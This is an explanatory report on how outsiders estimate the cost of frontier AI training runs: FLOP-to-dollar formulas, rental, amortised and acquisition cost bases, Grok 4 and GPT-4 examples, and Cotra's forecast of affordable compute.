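# Estimating the cost of frontier AI training runs: what a lab could afford and what it actually spent

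## Training runs and the ways to count their cost

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. They start out random, and a program adjusts them a little at a time as it processes trillions of words of text, until the model predicts the next word well. Developers then train the model in shorter phases to answer questions and carry out tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do the largest runs, and people in the field call these companies' newest models frontier models.

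AI labs seldom publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it. Some estimate how much the lab spent, while others estimate the largest run it could have afforded. An author may need both figures, but people often compare them as if they measured the same thing.

A training run requires an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Each one is a FLOP (floating-point operation), the unit used to count them. An ordinary processor does a few at a time. An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a chip that does a great many at once, and labs link thousands of accelerators with fast networks to train one model.

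*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from the research institute Epoch AI, attributes labs' aggressive expansion of training runs to the consistency with which more computation has produced better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. Training costs have grown more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, and better chips explain most of the difference. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing five by 1.49 gives a little under 3.4, which is close to the growth in costs, though this is only a rough check because the periods do not match exactly.

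### From FLOP to dollars

An estimate usually starts from the size of the run and converts it to time on chips, then to money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula to estimate the cost of training runs by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The bracketed part is the work one chip does in an hour, which is its top speed times its utilisation (the share of that speed it achieves in practice) times the number of seconds in an hour. Dividing the run's FLOP by this gives chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. The last term converts chip-hours into dollars.

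At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $160 million. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation it does about 1.25×10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run therefore takes about 80 million chip-hours, or roughly 37,000 chips working for 90 days. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The largest run is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

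The cost is proportional to the price and inversely proportional to utilisation, so halving one does the same damage as doubling the other:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1 | Cost at $2 | Cost at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 160 million | $160 million | $320 million | $640 million |
| 35% | 80 million | $80 million | $160 million | $320 million |
| 70% | 40 million | $40 million | $80 million | $160 million |

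The combinations at the corners of the table are far-fetched, but even Denain and Wu, who had good reason to be careful, allowed for utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3.00. For the 10^26 run, those ranges give a cost of $120 million to $560 million.

The size of the run can be shakier than either. When a developer discloses enough about a model, an estimator can count the operations directly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives the usual rule for language models: six FLOP for each parameter and each token of training text, a token being a word or part of one. Two of the six go on the model's prediction and four on working out how to adjust the parameters. By that rule a model of a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after reading about 17 trillion tokens. (Some models use only part of themselves on any given token, and for those only the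 active parameters count.)

When a developer discloses less, estimators work from hardware. OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model, took about 2,500 days of computing on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The 30% assumption doesn't affect a cost estimate if the same figure is used to convert the FLOP back to chip-hours, which are then multiplied by the price per chip-hour. Using a different utilisation makes the estimate wrong by the ratio of the two.

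Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. The best grade allows for an error of about a factor of three in either direction, which would put the example anywhere from about $50 million to $480 million. The worst allows for a factor of 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 has the worst grade because the estimate of its training run's size depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the duration.

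The peak speed that manufacturers publish for a chip depends on the number format. The H100 figure above is for 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu used a peak of 1.513×10^15 operations per second for the one model in their sample whose developer trained in an 8-bit format, on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. At that speed and the same utilisation, the 10^26 run would need 52 million chip-hours instead of 80 million.

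Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Denain and Wu used a lower figure because the H800 has slower memory and slower links to other chips than the H100. They used a still lower figure for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model improves by trial and error on tasks, because much of the computing in that phase goes into generating the attempts.

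The remaining input is the rental price, which varies with the type of contract and the date. Most large users rent on negotiated contracts of six months or more, whose terms do not appear in public listings. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing, put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the example run would have cost $136 million in October and $189 million in March on the same chip. Providers' posted on-demand prices are the easiest to look up, but they tend to stay flat for long stretches and then jump, often after contract prices have already moved. S&P Global Energy, better known for oil and gas price benchmarks, responded to this confusion by announcing daily reference prices for renting four Nvidia chips in late 2026.

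Chip rental prices also depend on the size of the block rented. Contract prices for Nvidia's newer B300 and GB300 chips eased by 10% in November 2026, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents such chips, replied that only small blocks were getting cheaper. He said prices for large blocks with fast networking were rising significantly, according to IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now*. Musk is one buyer and gave no percentages. Still, a run like the example needs tens of thousands of well-connected chips, so an average over all contracts may be the wrong price for it.

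A lab that owns its chips pays no hourly price, so the estimator has to choose a cost basis. Rental cost, which the example used, is what a cloud provider would have charged for the run. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware. Amortised cost is the share of that price for the part of the hardware's useful life the run used. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that acquisition costs were ten to a hundred times higher than amortised ones, so a dollar figure without a stated basis is close to meaningless.

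### Which computing belongs to the run

The formula gives the cost of whatever FLOP count the estimator enters, usually that of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a lab does a great deal of computing to train small models that test ideas, generate synthetic data (training material written by other models), and carry out runs that fail or produce models it never releases. This report uses "research computing" to mean all the computing that goes into developing models, including final runs. Denain and Wu observe that people who talk about the cost of training a frontier model often mean only the final run, which was a minority of research computing at all three companies they examined.

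A lab's total computing bill is larger still because it also includes inference, the running of finished models for users, so the cost of a training run can't be worked out from that total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### What a lab spent, could afford and could complete

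Realised spending is what a lab actually spent on a run, measured on a stated cost basis. The $160 million in the example is realised spending on a rental basis, if the run took place and the inputs are right.

An affordable run is the largest run that a lab's money could have bought at the prices of a stated date, whether or not enough chips were available. To find it, we run the formula backwards, from a budget to FLOP. If the lab in the example had $1 billion, it could buy 500 million chip-hours at $2 each, enough for about 6.2×10^26 FLOP. Which money to count is a judgement. If Anthropic's entire quarterly bill had gone on one run at the same price and speed, it would have bought about 6×10^27 FLOP, some twelve times as much as Grok 4, but left no computing for customers or experiments.

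A feasible run is the largest run that a lab could have completed in a stated time on chips it had or could obtain. Its size is estimated from the number of chips and days, not from the budget. If the same lab had 50,000 H100s and used them all for one run for 90 days, it could complete about 1.3×10^26 FLOP. The lab had enough money for a run six times as large as the one it carried out, but only enough chips for a run a third larger.

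The total compute of a run depends as much on its length as on the number of chips. Over nine months, those 50,000 H100s could complete about 4×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that nine months is also about the longest a run should last, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a lab planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones.

A family can similarly distinguish between the holiday it took, the most expensive one its savings would have covered, and the longest one its leave allowed.

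The largest data centres can now support very large training runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the biggest in December 2025, could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. By November 2026 the biggest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning its mix of chips has the same total speed as 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation the whole site could complete about 4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4.

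That figure assumes the site is used for nothing else, but it has other uses. When Musk commented on rental prices, he also asked for computing to rent for Grok's users, so that the company could devote the part of Colossus 2 it had not rented to others entirely to training. Estimates of a feasible run therefore depend on which chips the estimator counts as available, and outsiders can rarely see which ones are.

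### Where the choice of figure matters

Forecasters extrapolate either actual spending or available computing. Cottier and colleagues extended the past growth of actual spending, 2.4-fold a year on an amortised basis, and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The *Compute Forecast* that accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of AI development, instead projects that the computing available to the leading company will grow 3.4-fold a year and 40-fold by December 2027.

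Forecasts that extend the record of past runs and forecasts that extend computing capacity can agree for a while. A run's size is the speed of the chips devoted to it times how long it lasts, and Epoch AI finds that training times have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. If available computing grows 3.4-fold a year and the run always gets the same share of it, runs should grow about 4.8-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth on record. The match is partly luck, since the 3.4-fold rate is a forecast for a single company and the other rates describe the past of several. Epoch AI expects training times to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, extending the record of past runs will still give fivefold growth, but extending capacity will give 3.4-fold growth unless labs start giving a larger share of their chips to a single run.

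Some lawmakers have written thresholds in dollars, so whether a rule applies to a model can depend on how its training cost is counted and which date's prices are used.

Most readers see these figures in news stories about which company is ahead. A company that reports the rental cost of its final run will seem to have spent far less than a rival whose whole research budget has been reported, even if the two did much the same work. A final run may also be cheap largely because the company was behind the frontier and could skip some experiments by learning from the leaders what works. A lab with a great many chips may do a small run only because it had other uses for its chips that quarter.

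## The view that cost means what was spent

Of the three figures, only realised spending describes something that happened. A lab ran a certain number of chips for a certain number of days, and somebody paid for them. Outsiders may estimate that spending badly, but they can improve the estimate when a developer or a journalist reveals a chip count or a training time. Nobody can check the figure for an affordable run this way, because the lab never did that run.

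Spending also reflects a developer's judgment about how large a run is worth paying for. A company with $10 billion in the bank could in principle put all of it into one model. If it spends $500 million, it has weighed a bigger run against other uses of the money, knowing more than any outsider about what the bigger run was likely to bring. Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) gives a similar reason for counting in dollars as well as FLOP. Because chips get cheaper, the FLOP used in the largest runs would grow even if nobody spent more on them, so the dollar figure is a better guide to how much developers are willing to spend.

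Records of past spending also help identify projections that are too high. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, extrapolated from a few years of very fast growth in computing and put the largest training run of 2021 at about $450 million. Cottier replied that almost certainly no known, published model had cost that much, and was 70% confident that the most expensive run of that year had used less than $45 million of computing.

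### How to price a run that has already happened

The best-known estimates of actual spending come from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) and the longer paper it summarises. They cover the final training runs of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. The estimated cost of each run is roughly the part of the chip cluster's value that the run used up, plus the cost of energy.

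The estimator starts with the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run, taken from the developer or credible press reports. These give the chip-hours, which the estimator can instead work out from the run's FLOP, as in the previous section. If nobody had reported a run's length, the paper assumes 33 days, the median of the known cases.

Estimators then need the price of a chip. Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-centre chips, so they look for the earliest credible price in the press or from resellers. Chips also have to be installed in servers, which include ordinary processors, memory and fast links between chips. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of three Nvidia chips with the prices of servers built on them and found that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips.

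Google's TPUs are harder to price because Google has never sold them. The paper takes the geometric mean of two guesses, one of what the chip costs to make and one of what Nvidia would have charged for a comparable chip. For the fourth-generation TPU, the guesses are about $2,200 and $12,100, which gives roughly $5,200. Because the guesses are so far apart, any cost estimate for a Google model is less certain than one for a model trained on Nvidia chips.

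The chips may be a year or two old when the run begins, so the next step is to subtract the value they have lost by then. Cottier and colleagues assume that an old chip loses value as fast as new chips improve. In the data they used, new chips offered about 38% more computation per dollar each year, so a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. They count this loss from 90 days after a chip first goes on sale, to allow for delivery.

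The run then pays for the value that disappears while it is using the chips:

hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. This rate is slightly higher than 28% because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line, which overstates the cost of a 90-day run by about 4%. The switches and cables that join servers into a cluster make up about 19% of the cluster's price, so the method adds 23% to the cost of the servers.

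The estimator calculates the cost of electricity last. He or she takes the server's rated power, assumes that servers with Nvidia chips draw about 75% of it on average, adds 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution, and multiplies by the industrial price of electricity.

The assumed rate at which chips lose value affects the cost estimates less than one might expect. A faster decline lowers the chips' value at the start of the run but raises the share of that value the run uses up, so the two effects partly cancel. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.14 powers of ten per year, the figure behind the 38%, to 0.10, costs fell by 15% on average. When they raised it to 0.18, costs rose by 10%. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49% a year is about 0.17 in the same units, which is inside that range.

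The method can't account for a shortage. H100 rental prices rose between October 2025 and March 2026, while under the formula the chip steadily lost value. The method would therefore probably underestimate the cost of a run in early 2026.

### What the history shows

By this method, the cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in the latest version of the paper. Cottier and colleagues also priced the same runs at cloud rental rates and found growth of 2.5-fold a year, with costs about twice as high on average. The paper has been revised, so their June 2024 summary has different numbers: 2.6-fold for rental and an interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for the main result, though that is a 95% interval and so naturally wider.

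I would trust the growth rate well ahead of the cost of any particular model.

An error that affects every model equally, such as hardware prices that are all 30% too high, does not change the growth rate. The rate also hardly changed when Cottier and colleagues counted the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten. Estimates for individual models are much less certain. The paper's 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure for a model trained on Nvidia chips, and from 0.2 to 5 times for one trained on TPUs. Most of this uncertainty comes from the chip price and the number of chip-hours, which could be off by a factor of three.

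The paper also compares its estimates with spending on two models. BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, had a budget of about $3 million. Its final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate was $0.8 million and the rental estimate $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, the training logbook gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or just under $2 million. The amortised estimate was $0.7 million and the rental estimate $1.5 million. The amortised estimate was closer for BLOOM and the rental estimate for OPT-175B, but the amortised estimate was too low both times. Both models date from 2022 and cost a few million dollars at most, so they are a weak test for a run that cost hundreds of times as much.

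A final run is only part of what a model costs. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues added up everything from the first experiments to publication, including salaries and shares given to staff:

| Item | Share of development cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware (chips, servers, networking) | 47–64% |
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% |
| Electricity | 2–6% |

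By the paper's own mark-ups, chips are about half of the hardware bill, or between a quarter and a third of the total. Staff cost as much as chips. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors to GPT-4's 284 and partly because Google gets its TPUs cheaply. Without equity, staff make up between a fifth and a third of the total. The hardware cost of development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, but the staff share barely changed. According to the paper, there are too few models to project this trend forward. Its estimates also leave out the data-centre building and the cost of acquiring training data.

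### The dispute over the price basis

Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. Cottier's 2023 study put the cost of computing for the final run at $3.2 million. Lennart Heim, who studies computing and AI policy, had put it at $9 million to $23 million. Cottier noted that the study's figures were often ten times lower than those of sources such as Heim, and attributed the gap to how the computing was priced. Heim had estimated the cost to somebody other than Google of renting chips from a cloud provider, while Cottier had spread the purchase price of the hardware over two years of constant use.

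GPT-3 is a cleaner example because both sides published their inputs. Lambda, a cloud company, estimated the cost at $4.6 million, and Cottier estimated $1.1 million. Lambda used its own on-demand price of $1.50 an hour for a V100, which is 2.9 times the 52 cents an hour that Cottier got by spreading a purchase price of about $9,030 over two years. Lambda also assumed 25% utilisation where Cottier assumed 35%, a difference of another factor of 1.4. Together, the two differences account for a factor of 4.0, nearly the whole gap.

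Neither side was quite right about PaLM, as Cottier said. The highest rental estimate, $23.1 million, was too high because cloud prices include the provider's profit. In August 2022 Google Cloud took 55% off its TPU prices for customers who committed to three years, and presumably still made money. That discount lowers the estimate to $10.4 million, and Google's own cost would have been lower still. The $3.2 million estimate was too low because it left out electricity and networking and took the price of computation from a trend line for all graphics chips, when data-centre chips cost more. Estimates based on the chips developers actually used were about twice as high as the trend-line ones, and Epoch AI's best guess was that true costs were twice as high again. That makes about $13 million for PaLM, which is more than the discounted rental estimate.

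A third method gives much higher estimates than the other two. It counts the full purchase price of the cluster that trained the model, plus salaries, electricity and upkeep for the year or so the work took. The argument is that the low hourly prices used in rental estimates require commitments of several years, which cover most of a chip's useful life, so anyone who signs such a contract for one 90-day run has in effect bought the chips on instalments.

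GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars on this basis. That is roughly in line with OpenAI's projections for 2022, the year it trained the model, of $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. Renting the same hardware for the final run alone would have cost about $60 million at long-commitment prices. Dividing the $90 million for hardware over the whole of GPT-4's development by 2.2, the paper's median ratio of total computing to the final run, puts the amortised cost of that run at about $40 million. All four figures, from $40 million to $500 million, are defensible, and all get called "the cost of training GPT-4".

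Charging one model for the whole cluster is a problem because the lab still has the cluster afterwards. If the first model is charged the full price, the second is free, and if both are, the purchase is counted twice. Estimates for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, show how large the difference can be. *Wired* reported in 2017 that it had trained on hardware costing as much as $35 million, while a trend-line estimate was $1.5 million. Cottier assumed that the chips had also done other work, and guessed that the run's true cost was at least $17 million.

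### One cluster on three bases

The 10^26 FLOP run from the previous section needs about 37,000 H100s for 90 days, or 80 million chip-hours. We can price it on all three bases by assuming that each H100 costs $24,000, the run starts a year after the chips became available, electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the chips rent for $2 an hour.

Each chip, with its share of the server and the network, costs $24,000 × 1.64 × 1.23, or about $48,000. The cluster costs $1.8 billion.

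A year's decline lowers the $48,000 to $35,000. At a yearly loss of 0.32 of that value, each chip-hour costs $1.29 and 80 million chip-hours cost $103 million. Epoch AI's assumptions for xAI's Memphis cluster imply about 1.28 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment. The run would therefore use about 102 gigawatt-hours of electricity, costing $10 million.

| Basis | What it charges to the run | Cost | Question it answers |
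|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised | Lost value of the chips, plus electricity | $113 million | What does one more run cost a lab that owns the chips? |
| Rental | Chip-hours at $2 | $160 million | What would it cost an outsider to rent the chips and repeat it? |
| Acquisition | The whole cluster | $1.8 billion | How much capital does a newcomer need? |

The amortised figure depends on how one writes off the hardware. Spreading the $48,000 evenly over two years, the life Cottier assumed in 2023, gives $2.76 an hour and about $220 million, which is more than the rent. Spreading it over four years gives about $110 million. Cottier's 2023 estimates were low despite the short life because they counted only the chips, not the servers or networking.

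Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, so the cost of one more run depends on what the lab would otherwise have done with them. If the cluster would have stood idle, the extra cost is the $10 million of electricity. If the lab could have rented the chips out, the run cost it the $160 million it gave up. The amortised figure lies between these and makes most sense for a lab that keeps its chips busy all year, as frontier labs try to.

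Cottier and colleagues recommend using amortised cost wherever feasible, since the developers of the largest models mostly use their own hardware or pay much less than posted prices. But a lab that rents its hardware actually spends the rent. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing in 2024, so its spending was its cloud bill, and the owners of the chips bore the amortised cost.

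The rental figure in the table assumes that a provider will rent out 37,000 linked H100s for exactly 90 days. A one-year minimum would raise the bill to $650 million, and a three-year minimum would raise it to $1.9 billion, slightly more than the price of buying the cluster. Such minimums are the best argument for the acquisition basis, but that argument depends entirely on which contracts are available. A lab that has other work for the chips after the run has no reason to charge the remaining months to one model.

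Newcomers also need a data centre to house the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The example cluster would draw about 63 megawatts at its peak, so at the same price per watt, the cluster and its building would cost about $2.4 billion up front. That is a third more than the $1.8 billion above, which doesn't include a building.

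### Grok 4 and the costliest runs of 2026

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, and gets the same total from two methods. The first multiplies the hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. The second uses the pace of hardware improvement to estimate how long the chips will hold their value, assigns the run its share of their cost, and adds electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

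Both methods start from the same 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. Epoch AI inferred the hours from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it describes xAI's public statements as often vague. Varying only the price gives a total between about $470 million and $540 million. If the hours could be wrong by a factor of three, as Cottier and colleagues allowed for other models, the range is more like $160 million to $1.5 billion.

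The other inputs also appear uncertain. Epoch AI puts the size of the run at 5×10^26 FLOP. Doing that in 246 million H100-hours implies a utilisation of 57% at the chip's 16-bit speed, above the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical. At 35% the run would have needed about 400 million hours and cost $800 million. But charging the 246 million hours at the amortised rate from the example cluster gives only about $350 million. "About $500 million" is a fair summary, as long as readers don't rely on the first digit.

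Set beside earlier estimates, Grok 4 shows the two bases drawing together:

| Model | Amortised | Rental |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $1.1 million | $4.6 million |
| PaLM (2022) | $3.2 million | $9–23 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about $40 million | about $60 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | $490 million |

Part of the reason is that the amortised estimates have become more complete. Those for GPT-3 and PaLM cover only chips.

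In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month up to July 2026 and reports a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, on the amortised basis and in 2023 dollars. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, close to the cost of Grok 4 after inflation. A tenfold rise over the three years and four months since GPT-4's release means the record doubled each year on average, which is slower than 2.4-fold a year. But if Grok 4 set the current record, the rise took only two years and four months, or 2.7-fold a year, and the record has not risen in the year since.

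Spending on single runs may not have levelled off. The chart covers only the models for which Epoch AI has a cost estimate, and Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest *known* run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, but in the report's view they have really grown, and the growth is hidden because these models are missing from the data.

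The first step of the method cannot be done without a chip count and a training time. When Epoch AI can neither reconstruct the hardware nor count the operations, it may estimate a model's training computation by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training computation it knows. This would overstate the spending of a lab that reached the same scores through better methods. Published figures differ widely even for Grok 4, about which xAI has disclosed a comparatively large amount. Stanford HAI puts the emissions from its training at about 73,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Epoch AI at about 154,000. Some of that gap may come from assumptions about the power supply rather than the chip-hours, but outsiders cannot measure either.

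## The view that what matters is what a lab could have trained

Even with a perfect record of past spending, a forecaster would not know how large a run a lab could do next, because labs often do smaller runs than they could. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, half a year after GPT-4.5. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate of about 5×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, against more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Over the same year OpenAI roughly quadrupled the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the smaller run did not mean that the company was shrinking.

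The computation used for training can also jump from one model to the next. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about as much computation as Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it, and that Claude Opus 4, released three months later, took about four times as much.

Regulators have the same difficulty over a longer period. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks. Lawmakers take years to write such a rule and then leave it in place, so it has to suit training runs that nobody has done yet. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

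A government could also pay for a training run. At the peak of the Apollo programme, the United States spent about 0.8% of its GDP on NASA, and the same share would be $244 billion a year today. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* estimates that three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2×10^29 FLOP, or 240 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody could predict a run of that size from past private spending.

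### Cotra's method

The best-known estimate of what a lab could train comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when somebody could train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Most of the report concerns how much computation that would take, which Cotra estimated from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The rest concerns the largest final training run that anybody could and would pay for in a given year:

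affordable FLOP in year t = spending in year t × FLOP per dollar in year t

The spending forecast starts at $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025. As of 2020, the most expensive run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at about 1.3×10^23 FLOP and $1 million. Cotra guessed that companies had already done unpublished runs two to eight times as large. Spending would have to double about every six months to grow from that level to $1 billion by 2025, which seemed consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google.

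To estimate growth after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from 2040. At the end of 2019 Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies tend to be worth about ten times their cash, and Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that could produce transformative AI. It could then spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by 2040. Salaries, data and experiments would make the whole project cost two to ten times as much as its final run, which left about $100 billion for the run.

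Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling roughly every two years. (The exact figure is 2.3 years. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, uses 2.5 years for Cotra's forecast from 2025 onwards.)

Because spending cannot double forever, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) caps spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which it assumes will grow 3% a year. The cap is based on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains how these projects lead to the 1% figure in a summary posted under the report. Transformative AI would be worth more than either project, so a country might spend 1% of GDP a year on it for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much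 as the final run, the run would cost 1% of one year's GDP. At today's American GDP of about $30 trillion, and with spending doubling every two years, projected spending reaches the cap in the early 2040s.

The other half of the formula is price-performance. Cotra took the rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, and assumed that a run would achieve a third of the chip's top speed. She projected that a dollar would buy 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, levelling off after improving about two-million-fold. She called these estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

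Multiplying the two halves gives the affordable run for any year:

| Year | Spending on the run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4×10^17 | 4×10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | 5×10^17 | 7×10^26 FLOP |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6×10^18 | 9×10^27 FLOP |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6×10^19 | 5×10^30 FLOP |

### How the forecast has done

The largest known run of 2025, Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a forecast from 2020 was right to within about 25%.

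The compute forecast was accurate partly by luck, because errors in the spending and price-performance forecasts roughly cancelled. Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million is about $400 million in the 2020 dollars that Cotra used, so the spending forecast was 2.5 times too high. Each of those dollars bought about 1.3×10^18 FLOP, so the price-performance forecast was more than three times too low. However, the estimate of Grok 4's cost is so uncertain that the spending forecast may not have been wrong.

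In August 2022 Cotra revised the forecast and made it worse. After technology shares fell, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was "a little less likely". She also raised the 2025 price-performance figure almost tenfold, to 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar. She gave three reasons for this: Nvidia's A100 did two to three times as much work per dollar as the V100, big companies paid a third to a half of the posted rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. Each reason was sensible, but at $1 billion the new figure implies a run of 3.8×10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times the size of Grok 4. To get that much computation per dollar at 50% utilisation, a lab would have had to rent H100s for less than 60 cents an hour.

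Cotra still did much better than a group of forecasters who started from existing runs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, how much the computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost. Their median answer was $35 million. Hadshar reports that many of them applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and that one team noted training costs had stayed around $10 million for years. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months after the deadline, cost about $400 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate that a commenter cites under *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

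A careful extrapolation from past spending can be more accurate. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4 and applying the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues found gives about $310 million by July 2025, which is closer to Grok 4's cost than Cotra's $1 billion. But Cottier and colleagues had four more years of data than Cotra did.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) concludes that Cotra's forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close. Her report's median date for transformative AI, 2050, now looks some twenty years too late, and Alexander mostly blames its forecast of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a lab reach the same result with less computation. Cotra expected about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data show 200%. That error affects how much a lab gets out of each FLOP but not how many FLOP it could afford.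 Alexander also faults the model for ignoring the growing length of runs. This matters less for an estimate based on rental prices, because a longer run uses more chip-hours, which the spending figure already covers.

However, only the $1 billion figure for 2025 has really been tested. The path after that describes what a company would pay if it thought the run might produce transformative AI, and nobody knows whether any company has yet thought so about a particular run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. At Cotra's ratio of project cost to run cost, that would pay for a run of $5 billion to $25 billion, while her path has $1.4 billion for that year. The path has been a good guide to what labs spent, but it is already far too low as an estimate of what a lab could afford.

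### A budget turned into chips

A hardware engineer asked a narrower question in *Largest AI model (in terms of compute) in 2 years* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If somebody spent $10 billion on AI hardware now, how large a run could they finish within two years? The engineer spent about ten hours on the answer, as a work test for a research job, and had no experience with AI hardware in particular. The method is easy to follow:

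FLOP = (budget ÷ cost per chip) × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 cost about $30,000 by itself, but a server with eight of them cost $400,000 to $500,000, or $50,000 to $62,500 a chip. At those prices, $10 billion buys 160,000 to 200,000 chips. Renting cost more. At $5 an hour, a three-year commitment costs about $131,000 a chip, so the same budget covers only 76,000. The engineer settled on 100,000 to 200,000 chips.

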